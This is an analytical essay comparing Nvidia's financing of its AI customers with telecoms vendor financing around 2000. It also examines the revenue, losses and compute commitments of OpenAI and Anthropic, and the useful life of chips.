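The downturn hit suppliers almost immediately. Cisco (2001) reported that its sales had been growing by more than 60% a year until December 2000. Five months later, in Cisco's third-quarter results, its chief executive, John Chambers, said the slowdown might be "the fastest deceleration any company of our size has ever experienced". Components had been scarce during the boom, so Cisco had stockpiled them and signed contracts for more. It took a charge of $2.25 billion for inventory it no longer expected to use, almost as much as the total it had promised in loans to customers.

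Lucent's financing of Winstar shows how a loan could tie a supplier to a failing customer. *CFO* reported that Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion line of credit in October 1998 and became its main secured lender. *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* (Gregson, 2001) reports that in April 2001 Winstar missed about $75 million of interest payments, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, alleging breach of their supply agreement. Tunguz adds that Lucent had refused Winstar a final loan of $90 million and wrote off $700 million. Lucent later lost a court case over payments it had received from Winstar, and planned a further charge of $300 million. Winstar's lawyers thought the ruling could set a precedent for treating suppliers that finance their customers as insiders, who may have to return any payments they received in the year before a bankruptcy.

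Repossessing the equipment did not solve the problem. eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* reported that Jato, a small carrier, returned all its equipment to Lucent, its biggest creditor. Lucent's policy was to refurbish and resell returned equipment, which then competed with Lucent's own new products.

Outside lenders made matters worse by withdrawing. Nortel had been able to pass much of its customer financing on to them, but in 2001 few would take it. Nortel warned that it would have to support far more of the lending itself, just as its customers were defaulting. According to Tech Monitor, it set aside $767 million for unpaid customer debts and $750 million for unwanted inventory in the third quarter.

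Suppliers did avoid some losses in the slump because customers no longer met the conditions for borrowing. Nortel's unused commitments fell from $4.1 billion to $1.6 billion during 2001, but the company also lost the orders that this credit would have paid for.

Moody's rated Lucent's debt A2, well within investment grade, until 21 December 2000. By August 2001 all three main rating agencies rated it below investment grade, and Lucent could no longer use the short-term debt market it had relied on.

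The established carriers then cut their spending too. Lucent's two largest customers in 2000 were Verizon and AT&T, which together provided 23% of its revenue and had far stronger businesses than Winstar. Lucent estimated that large carriers had cut capital spending by more than 25% since the end of 2001, and that spending on American landline networks had fallen by about 40%. Lucent's revenue fell by 26% in 2001 and 42% in 2002.

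CRN's *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter* (2002) gives Lucent's net losses for those two years as $16.2 billion and $11.8 billion. Provisions for bad debts and customer financing came to $3.5 billion, an eighth of the combined losses. Most of the losses came from the collapse in sales and the cost of shrinking a company that had prepared for growth.

Redfield recorded a fall in Lucent's share price from $84.25 in December 1999 to about $13.31 on 2 January 2001, more than three months before Winstar's bankruptcy. Shareholders lost roughly $235 billion of market value, nearly thirty times the credit Lucent had promised. Lucent had disclosed the loans. Redfield, an accountant, read the disclosures, thought they looked acceptable at first glance and rated the shares a long-term "strong buy" for investors who could tolerate risk.

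### How closely the AI deals match

Tunguz compared Lucent's 24% with 67% for Nvidia, but $100 billion of the $110 billion he counted for Nvidia was the OpenAI plan, which never became a contract. A better comparison counts the $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments that Nvidia had taken on by August 2026, plus the further $25 billion it had agreed to invest. These total about 53% of a year's sales at the pace of the six months to July, more than double Lucent's proportion. However, Nvidia will pay little of the $164.5 billion if its customers prosper.

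Neoclouds and AI developers closely match the new carriers in needing investors' money to keep buying. The match is looser for the hyperscalers. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated $451 billion of cash from their operations in 2024, by Tunguz's count, and can pay for chips themselves. But their ability to pay may not protect suppliers. In the telecoms collapse, Lucent's sales fell by more than half in two years, even though Verizon and AT&T did not go bankrupt.

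Nvidia also depends on few buyers, probably fewer than Lucent did. Tunguz put its two largest customers at 39% of revenue in 2025. Nvidia's direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so the figure does not show who ends up using the chips. Still, a change of plan at one hyperscaler could matter more to Nvidia than the failure of several neoclouds.

Suppliers are treating sales as proof of lasting demand, which is perhaps the closest match to the dot-com bubble. Cisco ordered parts for growth that did not arrive, and its inventory charge equalled about 10% of a year's sales. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers were $279 billion in July, or 78% of a year's sales at its recent pace. It would not lose all of that in a slump, since it could use some of the parts and renegotiate some of the contracts. But these commitments could still cost Nvidia more than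 the circular deals, which have received more attention.

Much of the fibre laid in the telecoms boom sat idle. Tunguz's figure, that networks were using less than 0.002% of the fibre's capacity, seems to compare traffic with what the fibre could theoretically carry with better equipment, so it overstates the waste. But in 2025 Microsoft and Amazon reported that they were short of AI computing capacity. Chip sales are therefore better evidence of real use than fibre sales were, though the users may not be paying enough to cover the cost.

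The AI deals resemble the part of the advertising boom in which start-ups spent investors' cash at Yahoo. An AI developer that pays for computing with money from a funding round likewise gives its supplier real revenue that may not last. Capacity swaps are a poor match, because Nvidia's customers receive chips that they can run.

The last part of the comparison is that supplier and customer fail together. That risk depends partly on whether the supplier lends money or buys shares. In 1998 Leslie Rogers, who ran Lucent's customer lending in North America, said that suppliers were not part-owners of carriers and that "loans are not investments without repayment expectations", according to RCR Wireless' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers*. Nvidia often buys shares in its customers. A customer cannot default on shares, so Nvidia's stake will not push it into bankruptcy as missed interest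 payments did Winstar. But if the customer fails anyway, shareholders are paid last, whereas Lucent had a claim on the equipment.

Nvidia's guarantees and promises to rent computing are closer to the telecoms loans, because they would cost it most in a slump. Other lenders have accepted chips as security, and CoreWeave alone had $10.45 billion of such debt in 2025, by Tunguz's count. If lenders seized the chips and sold them cheaply, Nvidia would have to compete with its own used chips, as Lucent did with Jato's used Lucent equipment.

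The comparison with the dot-com bubble is weakest on Nvidia's finances. In 1999 Lucent reported a net profit of $4.8 billion while its continuing operations used up $1.6 billion of cash, and it had to borrow to keep lending. By September 2000 its customers were taking 114 days to pay, against about 60 for Nvidia's in mid-2026. Lucent's gross margin that year was 42%, against about 75% for Nvidia, so it had far less room to absorb an unpaid bill. Nvidia's guarantees and other commitments to customers equalled less than nine months of its operating profit.

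Those profits would shrink in a slump, but Nvidia could probably survive losses on its customers that would have ruined Lucent. Nvidia's shareholders have less protection. Lucent's shares had lost 84% of their value when the company still had an investment-grade rating and most of its customer loans had not yet gone bad.

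## The case that the deals are sound investment

Defenders of the deals accept that money passes from suppliers to customers and back. They argue that it pays for equipment people already want to use, and that the suppliers can afford to lose it. Most of them have something to sell, including Denny Fish, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, which sells technology funds. In *Dispelling the boogeyman of AI circularity*, marketing material for professional investors, Fish (2025) replied to the critics eleven days after Jensen-Humphreys of Quilter had called vendor financing a red flag. He preferred the word "flywheel", arguing that investment pays for more computing, which makes better AI products, which attract paying users and then more investment.

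Nvidia has defended itself in similar terms. According to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Tries to Defend Against Circular Dealmaking Accusations*, Kress told investors in August 2026: "We know some will call this circular financing. We see it differently." She expected excellent returns and said the company's risk was limited. In late October, Huang told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that it was wrong to accuse Nvidia of inflating an AI bubble by investing in its customers (*Nvidia-Chef weist Kritik an Investitionen in Kunden zurück*, 2026).

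### Shares bought out of profits

Telecoms suppliers lent to carriers that had little income, and Lucent had to borrow to keep lending, whereas Nvidia can invest money it has already earned. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares and other equity, about 36% of its operating profit. In the following quarter it made a net profit of $65.3 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. If its whole $99 billion portfolio became worthless, the loss would equal less than four months of operating profit at that quarter's rate.

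Fish bases his case mainly on the difference between debt and equity. He argues that suppliers in the 1990s lent to fill their order books and had only a short-term commercial interest in the borrower. An investor that owns shares, he says, has to care about the customer's long-term prospects, because "the financing partner benefits only when its customer is successful".

In a hypothetical case, a supplier puts $10 billion into a customer worth $100 billion, either as a loan or in return for a tenth of the shares. The table shows what the supplier gains and gives up by choosing shares. It leaves out interest and assumes that the customer has no other debts.

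| Customer's later value | Supplier recovers from a loan | Supplier's shares are worth |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| $50 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Shares pay three times as much as the loan if the customer triples in value, but they do worse in both of the bad outcomes, so the loan is safer for the supplier. In a slump, shares help the customer, which has no repayments to miss and may survive long enough to place more orders.

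The critics' best answer is that an AI developer's shares will lose value just when it has trouble raising money for chips, so a supplier that invested in it loses sales and investment value at the same time. Spreading the money over many companies gives limited protection if they all depend on the same demand. *Huangs Rücktritt verunsichert die KI-Start-up-Szene* (Dobler, 2026) put Nvidia's holdings at $48 billion in 229 start-ups, an average of about $210 million each. But if that total includes the $30 billion Nvidia was reportedly investing in OpenAI, OpenAI alone accounts for more than 60% of it.

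Fish also overstates how far owning shares in a customer aligns the chip maker's interests with the customer's. A chip maker profits from the sale as soon as it delivers the chips, and at Nvidia's margins that profit can outweigh the loss of its whole stake. So it still has a reason to support a customer with doubtful prospects, though a weaker one than if it expected to be repaid with interest.

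His argument covers less of Nvidia's support now than it did in 2025. By August 2026, Nvidia had taken on $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, which is more than its portfolio of shares is worth. A guarantor is much like a lender. It has to pay when the customer cannot, and it does not share in the customer's growth unless it negotiates something extra, such as the warrants Nvidia has from some cloud companies.

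A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to repay, and its price rises when investors think default is more likely. *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that insuring Nvidia's debt cost a record 0.82% a year, or $82,000 for every $10 million. Huang called the criticism of the deals "ridiculous". Nvidia's shares had fallen by 4.5% the previous morning as investors reacted to news of the planned guarantee for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026).

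The price is a record but still low. If creditors recovered 40% of their money after a default, the usual assumption in this market, a premium of 0.82% would imply a default risk of roughly 1.4% a year. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of insurance want a profit. The price also dates from when the proposed guarantee was close to $250 billion, more than twice the final limit. So the creditors' view supports Kress on one point, that the deals are unlikely to bankrupt Nvidia.

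### Chips in use and idle fibre

Telecoms companies laid long-distance fibre before most homes had a fast "last mile", the connection between the network and the customer's building. A household with a dial-up modem could not watch films online, however much fibre ran between cities. BNP Paribas Asset Management's *Artificial intelligence: Not a bubble… yet* argues that AI companies don't have this problem, because their customers already own smartphones and have fast internet connections. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after its launch.

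Fish also says the AI industry expected to need most of its chips for training models, then found that running the models took far more computing than planned, especially when a model generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A developer can therefore use new chips to serve its existing users, while a carrier with new fibre had to wait for its users to get better connections.

Buyers seem to be putting the chips to use quickly. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month. The previous generation, Grace Blackwell, took twice as long.

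Older chips have stayed in use too, which matters because critics have questioned how long they last. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, put their useful life at two to three years and accused the cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming a longer one. A company that spends $60 billion on chips deducts $10 billion a year from its profits if it expects them to last six years, but $20 billion if it expects three. In late 2025 Kress replied that customers were still fully using six-year-old chips, according to RankiaPro. A chip that is too slow to train a leading model can do less demanding work, and better software can speed it up. In May 2026 Huang said that chips Nvidia had sold four or five years earlier were "rising in price faster than good wine", according to a transcript from the Milken Institute (2026).

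If Huang is right about prices, Burry's estimate was too low for those chips. But old chips are worth more while new ones are scarce, and their price can fall quickly when the shortage ends, so current resale prices are a poor guide to what the chips in the Ohio data centres would fetch in a slump.

Idle chips would also be a worse investment than idle fibre. Fibre can lie unused for years and still carry traffic when demand arrives, but a chip left idle for three years loses much of its working life, even on Kress's estimate. The defenders have good evidence that the industry has so far avoided the telecoms companies' mistake, but less reason to think that making it would cost little.

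In an October 2026 interview with BG2, a technology investment podcast, Huang said he expected land, electricity and construction to hold back the industry more than chips in 2027, according to a Chinese summary by 砺石 (2026), *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？*. The summary puts announced demand for chips at about 50 gigawatts, but suitable sites at only 35 to 40. On those figures, about 20 to 30 percent of the chips would have no suitable site.

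Customers would probably delay many of those orders, and the gap would then lead to slower sales. If they took delivery anyway, Nvidia would record the sales while the chips sat in storage. High use of installed chips is therefore weaker evidence about 2027 than about 2026, and investors would need to know how many delivered chips are still waiting for power.

### Finance when capital is short

Fish thinks vendor financing is reasonable when the customer already has buyers for the product it sells, and unreasonable when supplier and customer are both hoping that buyers will appear. He puts the AI deals in the first group, because AI developers cannot get enough computing to meet demand, and the telecoms loans in the second.

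Suppose a two-year-old cloud company could build a data centre for $10 billion and rent it out for $3 billion a year. Its bank wants to know who will pay the rent for the next six years. Nvidia promises to rent whatever capacity the company can't let to others, so the bank makes the loan and the company buys Nvidia's chips. Without that promise, a useful data centre might not be built.

Nvidia may be better placed than a bank to take this risk. It receives orders from the whole industry, so it has a good idea of what computing is worth. It may also know who else would want the equipment if the first customer failed. Kress said in August that Nvidia's systems were "fungible and durable" and that other customers could take them over. But Nvidia, unlike a bank, earns a large profit on every system its support helps to sell, so it has more reason to be optimistic about the borrower.

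Moving equipment to another customer works well if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but badly if many fail at once, since the most likely replacements would also be short of money. The same is true of finding new tenants for buildings. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) described the guarantee as protecting the value of the data centres rather than OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's later quarterly report, which refers to parts of the lease and power payments, is more authoritative. Under either description, Nvidia's loss would depend heavily on whether another tenant wanted the site.

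The best evidence that the deals have not manufactured demand is that Nvidia cannot make enough chips. Huang said on the August call that Nvidia's revenue would have grown much faster without limits on supply. If OpenAI had been unable to pay for a chip in 2026, another company would probably have bought it, and Nvidia's sales would have been about the same. The telecoms suppliers' loans had a different effect in 2000, because the suppliers had no obvious buyers to replace many of the carriers that borrowed. The customers Nvidia funds may still help keep its prices high by competing for scarce chips.

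The shortage makes it harder to explain why Nvidia funds its customers, because a company that can sell everything it makes does not need to help people buy it. One likely reason is that supporting a customer can keep a rival's chips out of the customer's data centres, as the Ohio agreement largely does. Nvidia also gains by having more customers outside the few giant cloud companies, some of which design their own chips.

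Another reason is that Nvidia is trying to secure sales for later years, when it will be able to make more chips. Sites take years to build, so if land and power are about to become the main limits, it makes sense to help customers get them now. But this weakens the argument from scarcity, because Nvidia gave its guarantees and promises to rent computing during a shortage and may have to honour them during a glut.

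Fish thought the amounts were too small to worry about. He estimated that Nvidia's deals, once fully under way, might account for 10% of its possible sales over the period. That estimate now looks low, because Nvidia's equity investments alone equalled 24% of its revenue in the six months to July 2026, although not all of that money came back as orders. His figure for possible sales also depended on forecasts that yearly spending on AI infrastructure could rise from $600 billion in 2025 to as much as $4 trillion by the end of the decade. One of his sources was Brookfield, which itself invests in infrastructure.

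Defenders of the deals can point out that Nvidia's sales outside the largest cloud companies kept rising in the autumn, even though it reportedly tightened its terms. If this continues for several quarters, it will be much better evidence of independent demand than anything Fish had in 2025.

His account leaves out another risk of depending on a supplier. A customer that needs Nvidia's credit is exposed to changes at Nvidia unrelated to demand for AI, such as a change of chief executive. Customers with several lenders would have less reason to care who runs their chip supplier.

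### Buyers with other businesses

BNP Paribas Asset Management, like Jensen-Humphreys, stresses that the leading cloud companies had paid for most of their AI equipment with their own cash, whereas the companies that built the telecoms networks mostly borrowed. The cloud companies' advertising, online shopping and office software would still bring in money if AI disappointed. Steven Chiavarone, who helps run the share funds at the investment firm Federated Hermes, made a similar argument in *AI optimism, not exuberance* (2026). He called AI a boom and not a bubble, partly because investors were being more selective about weaker companies that spent heavily on it.

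Federated Hermes and BNP Paribas Asset Management both sell funds that invest in shares, and both were more cautious than their conclusions suggest. Chiavarone said Federated Hermes was watching circular financing and looking for signs of overinvestment. BNP Paribas Asset Management called circular relationships a red flag and worried about the risk to the wider financial system.

The cash is also less plentiful than it was. Gizmodo reported in August that Google's spending on AI had turned its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) negative for the first time since the company went public in 2004. A company in this position can still be very profitable, because it spreads the cost of a data centre over many years in its accounts. But it has to use savings or raise money to keep building at the same pace, and its managers will be quicker to cut back if the returns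 disappoint.

This argument applies mainly to orders that were never circular. It matters for the funded customers because their failure would do less harm if everyone else kept buying. But those other buyers include Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to AI developers they have invested in and would need fewer chips if those developers could not pay.

Huang argued in the BG2 interview that Nvidia depends on AI developers less than people think. He attributed 25% to 30% of the demand for its computing to five or six frontier labs, which develop the most advanced models. About a third came from older uses such as scientific simulation, fraud detection at Visa and Mastercard, and online recommendations of posts and products. He said this part would grow by 30% to 40% a year even without AI labs. The remaining third or so came from thousands of start-ups and newer cloud companies.

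These are Huang's own estimates, and the last group includes many of the companies that Nvidia supports. His figures are therefore better evidence against the fear that everything depends on OpenAI and Anthropic than against the worry about circular financing. The labs and the newer companies together make up roughly two-thirds of the demand he described. Some of the labs, such as Google's and Meta's, have rich parent companies, but much of the rest of this demand relies on investors' money.

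Johanna Kyrklund of Schroders, another fund company, has conceded that a bust could follow if growth disappoints. Huang's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on Nvidia. If demand from labs, start-ups and newer cloud companies halved in a year while demand from the older uses grew by 35%, total demand would fall by about 22%. That is far milder than Lucent's collapse, and Nvidia would probably remain profitable. But according to Kerravala, Nvidia has told investors to expect growth of roughly 75% in its next financial year, and it has ordered components accordingly. For every $100 of current sales, it would have planned for $175 and received $78, so it would have to cancel or write off a great deal, even with its older business intact.

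## Whether revenue can cover the commitments, and who loses if it cannot

Suppliers' funding of their customers matters little if people outside the AI industry soon pay enough to replace it. If they don't, the suppliers will have postponed a shortfall and made it larger. Most critics and defenders of the deals accept this, and disagree mainly about how soon people outside the industry will pay enough.

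Only final customers can bring in revenue from outside the AI industry. Suppose a household pays OpenAI $20, OpenAI pays Oracle $15 of it for computing, and Oracle pays Nvidia $10 of that for chips. The three companies report $45 of revenue between them, but the household has paid only $20. Growth in cloud revenue is therefore weak evidence of outside demand when the cloud company's customer is an AI developer. The revenue OpenAI and Anthropic collect from their own customers is a better measure, though it leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn by using AI in their older businesses.

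In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the two developers' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. The two companies took in about $27 billion between July and September, a pace of $108 billion a year, which roughly supports his figure. But companies choose how to annualise revenue, and the results can mislead. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that OpenAI reported about $50 billion of annualised revenue in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

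| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | $45 billion outflow expected in 2026 | $3.45 billion inflow in the first half of 2026 |
| Computing bill | $856 billion planned for 2026–30 | $895.4 billion signed, nearly half of it for the years to 2030 |
| Money to draw on | $122 billion raised in March 2026 | $146.6 billion at 30 September 2026 |

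The Anthropic column is the more reliable. It comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before listing its shares, and an amendment a week later that added third-quarter results. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim accounts are unaudited, but US law makes a company liable for false statements in such a filing. OpenAI's figures mostly reached the press through investors and a leaked presentation. Dina (2026) gathers the recent ones from the Financial Times and The Information in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

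### OpenAI's losses and plans

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The newsletter writer Ed Zitron, who obtained the audited accounts for 2025, reported a loss of about $38.5 billion in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). TechSpot's $21 billion loss is revenue minus the $34 billion of spending, so charges outside the ordinary business presumably explain the difference.

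As OpenAI grows, its losses are shrinking relative to sales. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost 50% higher than in the second, while the operating loss rose only from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI lost about $1.50 for every dollar of sales in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) calculates the third-quarter loss from profit margins reported in The Wall Street Journal. The $13.5 billion in the table includes share-based pay, which the adjusted figure probably excludes.

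OpenAI expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, but it still expects to use up $40 billion of cash in 2027, only $5 billion less than in 2026. If revenue arrives as cash, its spending must therefore rise from about $80 billion to $145 billion. If OpenAI spent that much but revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, it would use up $75 billion of cash in 2027 and $120 billion over the two years, nearly all the money it raised in March.

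OpenAI could slow its spending, but it has recently spent more than planned. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that cash use for 2026 was running about 80% above an earlier projection, which implies a projection of about $25 billion.

*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation in which OpenAI projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and total cash use of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Revenue would have to grow by about half every year to reach that level from $105 billion in 2027. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) reports in *AI太烧钱* that OpenAI projected $840 billion of revenue over the five years, slightly less than the $856 billion it planned to spend on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI expected the money it raised in March to run out in 2028.

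Between May and July, OpenAI lowered its forecast of cash use by $27 billion, even though its computing plan was far above the $600 billion it had given investors in February (the two computing totals may cover different things). Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. A landlord that borrows to build a data centre for OpenAI pays the builders now and collects rent for years afterwards. OpenAI uses less cash until the rent falls due, but the landlord takes on the debt, and its lender depends mainly on OpenAI remaining a tenant.

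OpenAI's rent under its contract with Oracle is $300 billion over about five years. That averages $60 billion a year, or 57% of OpenAI's forecast revenue for 2027. The payments will probably start lower and rise, which gives OpenAI some time, but its other sources of money are less dependable than they were in March. In early December it was still trying to complete a reduced funding round of $20 billion and had given investors more time to decide. Dina notes that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

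### Anthropic's commitments, year by year

Anthropic has come much closer to covering its costs with revenue. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar of computing costs at the end of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter.

Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter partly reflected strong demand. The company had not reserved enough computing capacity, so it paid $5 billion for capacity under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. It also took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

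Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year. The figure is far more than the company has ever spent, and it has caused confusion. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. The company had raised $141 billion by then and still held $131 billion.

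The $895.4 billion of purchases and leases is the stronger reason for concern. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) gives the amount due in the next twelve months and the share Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030. The table uses $440 billion for that share, which is described as "nearly half", and spreads the rest over the remainder of two decades, following Rijo's description.

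| Period | Approximate amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $370 billion | $114 billion |
| 2031 to 2046 | $455 billion | $28 billion |

Anthropic can easily afford the first year of these commitments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that its November share sale raised $81.3 billion, while Dina gives more than $100 billion. Even using the lower figure for the sale, Anthropic could meet the commitments until about the start of 2029 if it had no revenue and no other expenses.

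The commitments are harder to cover from late 2027 to 2030. Anthropic would need about $237 billion of yearly revenue, three and a half times its third-quarter pace, to spend $114 billion a year on computing and keep the $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing that it achieved in the spring. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, it would get there in less than a year. At 10% a quarter, it would take more than three years, until about the end of 2029, and the computing bills would rise well before revenue caught up. Growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

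Anthropic could avoid some of its $895.4 billion in commitments, since $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be terminated. But the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in seven of the largest contracts was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it.

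Anthropic has committed to spend billions on compute, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Most of its revenue comes from usage charges rather than subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by use can cut their bills the same day, without leaving altogether, by moving some of their work to a cheaper model. The new telecoms carriers of the dot-com era had the same problem, with debts fixed for years and subscribers who could switch, though none had revenue growing nearly as fast as Anthropic's.

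### Customers who depend on investors

Some of the revenue also comes from companies that depend on investors' money. A start-up might pay Anthropic $20 million a year for its models, build them into a tool for lawyers and collect $10 million from law firms. Anthropic would report $20 million of revenue, but venture capital would supply half of it. If the start-up could not raise more money, that half would disappear even if the lawyers were happy with the tool.

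Anthropic's customer numbers don't separate start-ups of this kind from banks and manufacturers. By the end of September, it had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year. About 250 had spent more than $10 million, and a well-funded start-up could be in either group. The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. So the growth probably doesn't come mainly from newcomers trying the product, but a start-up that was already a customer would also raise the figure if it spent new funding on Anthropic's products.

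Little of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue can be money that Nvidia invested in other start-ups. If Nvidia's $48 billion of holdings in start-ups includes $30 billion in OpenAI, it has put about $18 billion into the others. Even if they had spent all of that in one year on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it would make up only about a sixth of the two companies' revenue. The true share must be much smaller, because start-ups also pay staff and rent their own computing.

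Venture capital as a whole is a larger source. As an illustration, if start-ups that depend on it provided a quarter of the $108 billion and halved their spending in a slump, the two developers would lose $13.5 billion, an eighth of their revenue. They could make that up within months if revenue from other customers kept growing as it did in the summer. But investors who stopped funding start-ups would probably also be less willing to fund OpenAI, so it could lose revenue and capital at the same time.

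OpenAI has some protection because many of its customers are households, whose subscriptions do not depend on venture capital. However, its president said in November that businesses now provided most of its revenue, according to Landymore. OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising. Investors' cash inflated Yahoo's revenue partly because start-ups spent it on advertisements, but OpenAI's advertising was bringing in money at a rate of only about $1 billion a year in August, too little to distort its results yet.

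### Writing off the equipment

Revenue has to cover the cost of the equipment before it wears out or becomes obsolete. If the industry buys $1 trillion of equipment and writes it off evenly over five years, the cost is $200 billion a year before power, staff and interest. Over three years, it is $333 billion.

Electricity would add less to the yearly bill than the debate might suggest. At the prices Kress gave for Nvidia's systems in Ohio, $1 trillion would equip roughly 21 to 29 gigawatts. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $0.6 billion at an assumed 7 cents each, so the whole fleet would use $13 billion to $18 billion of electricity a year. Interest could cost more, at $60 billion in the first year if the owners borrowed the full trillion at 6%. The yearly bill would then be about $275 billion if the systems last five years, or $410 billion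 if they last three, before staff costs.

Nvidia's sales are a firm basis for repeating the calculation with actual capital expenditure in 2026. It sold about $272 billion of data-centre products in the nine months to 25 October. If sales in the next three months only match the October quarter, the total for the year will be about $380 billion. Tully says chips and other gear account for around 80% of a data centre's cost, which implies another $95 billion for buildings and the rest. These last much longer, and spreading their cost over twenty years would add only about $5 billion to the annual write-off. The table leaves them out, along with equipment from AMD, Google and other suppliers. Its last row uses Nvidia's guidance of roughly 75% growth for the following year.

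| Equipment | Cost | Yearly write-off over five years | Yearly write-off over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $1,000 billion | $200 billion | $333 billion |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, 2026 | $380 billion | $76 billion | $127 billion |
| Same, 2026 and 2027 together | $1,045 billion | $209 billion | $348 billion |

So the trillion dollars is no longer hypothetical. On present plans, customers will have bought that much from Nvidia alone in two years.

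AI developers do not have to pay for all of it. Huang attributed about a third of demand to older uses such as fraud detection and online recommendations. The other two-thirds would cost $139 billion a year over five years, or $232 billion a year over three. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027 and Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue total $173 billion, which would cover the first amount but not the second. This comparison is rough because it leaves out running costs and older chips, but it also assumes that Anthropic stops growing and that nobody else earns anything from AI. Still, it shows why Burry and Nvidia argued so fiercely about how long a chip lasts, since that could decide whether the same revenue covers the equipment.

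If the industry keeps buying chips, a longer chip life only delays the full yearly expense. If it spent $380 billion every year on chips with a five-year life, the yearly write-off would reach $380 billion in the fifth year. With a three-year life, it would reach that amount in the third. In both cases, customers eventually have to pay enough to cover the full yearly spending, but the five-year life gives the industry two more years to reach that level of revenue.

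### What the customers gain

Customers will keep paying only if they benefit from AI, and the results they report in surveys are less impressive than the developers' sales. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than in its previous survey. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

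In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had so far raised American output by about 0.3%. That gain lasts only as long as the construction, and the gains that would justify the data centres would have to come from using them.

The McKinsey figure is weaker evidence against AI than it looks. It counts how many companies see an effect, so it would not change if the same 37% gained three times as much. Competition can also hide a real benefit. If every law firm in a city uses AI to draft contracts faster, they may all have to cut their fees, so their clients gain while the firms' profits stay the same. But no firm can stop paying for AI, because it would then be slower and more expensive than its rivals. The developers' revenue would be secure in this case, even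 though a survey would find no increase in the firms' profits.

The low rate of use can support either side. Defenders see room for growth in the three-quarters of businesses that don't yet use AI. But more than 60% of computing and publishing firms already do, and these include many of the companies that build, fund or resell it. Sales among these companies can grow quickly for a while without showing that a hospital or a builder will pay as much. By the summer, employers had also begun to cap staff use of AI to control costs, as Barringer of Quilter Cheviot noted. They evidently found the tools useful enough to ration, but a cap also limits what developers can charge them.

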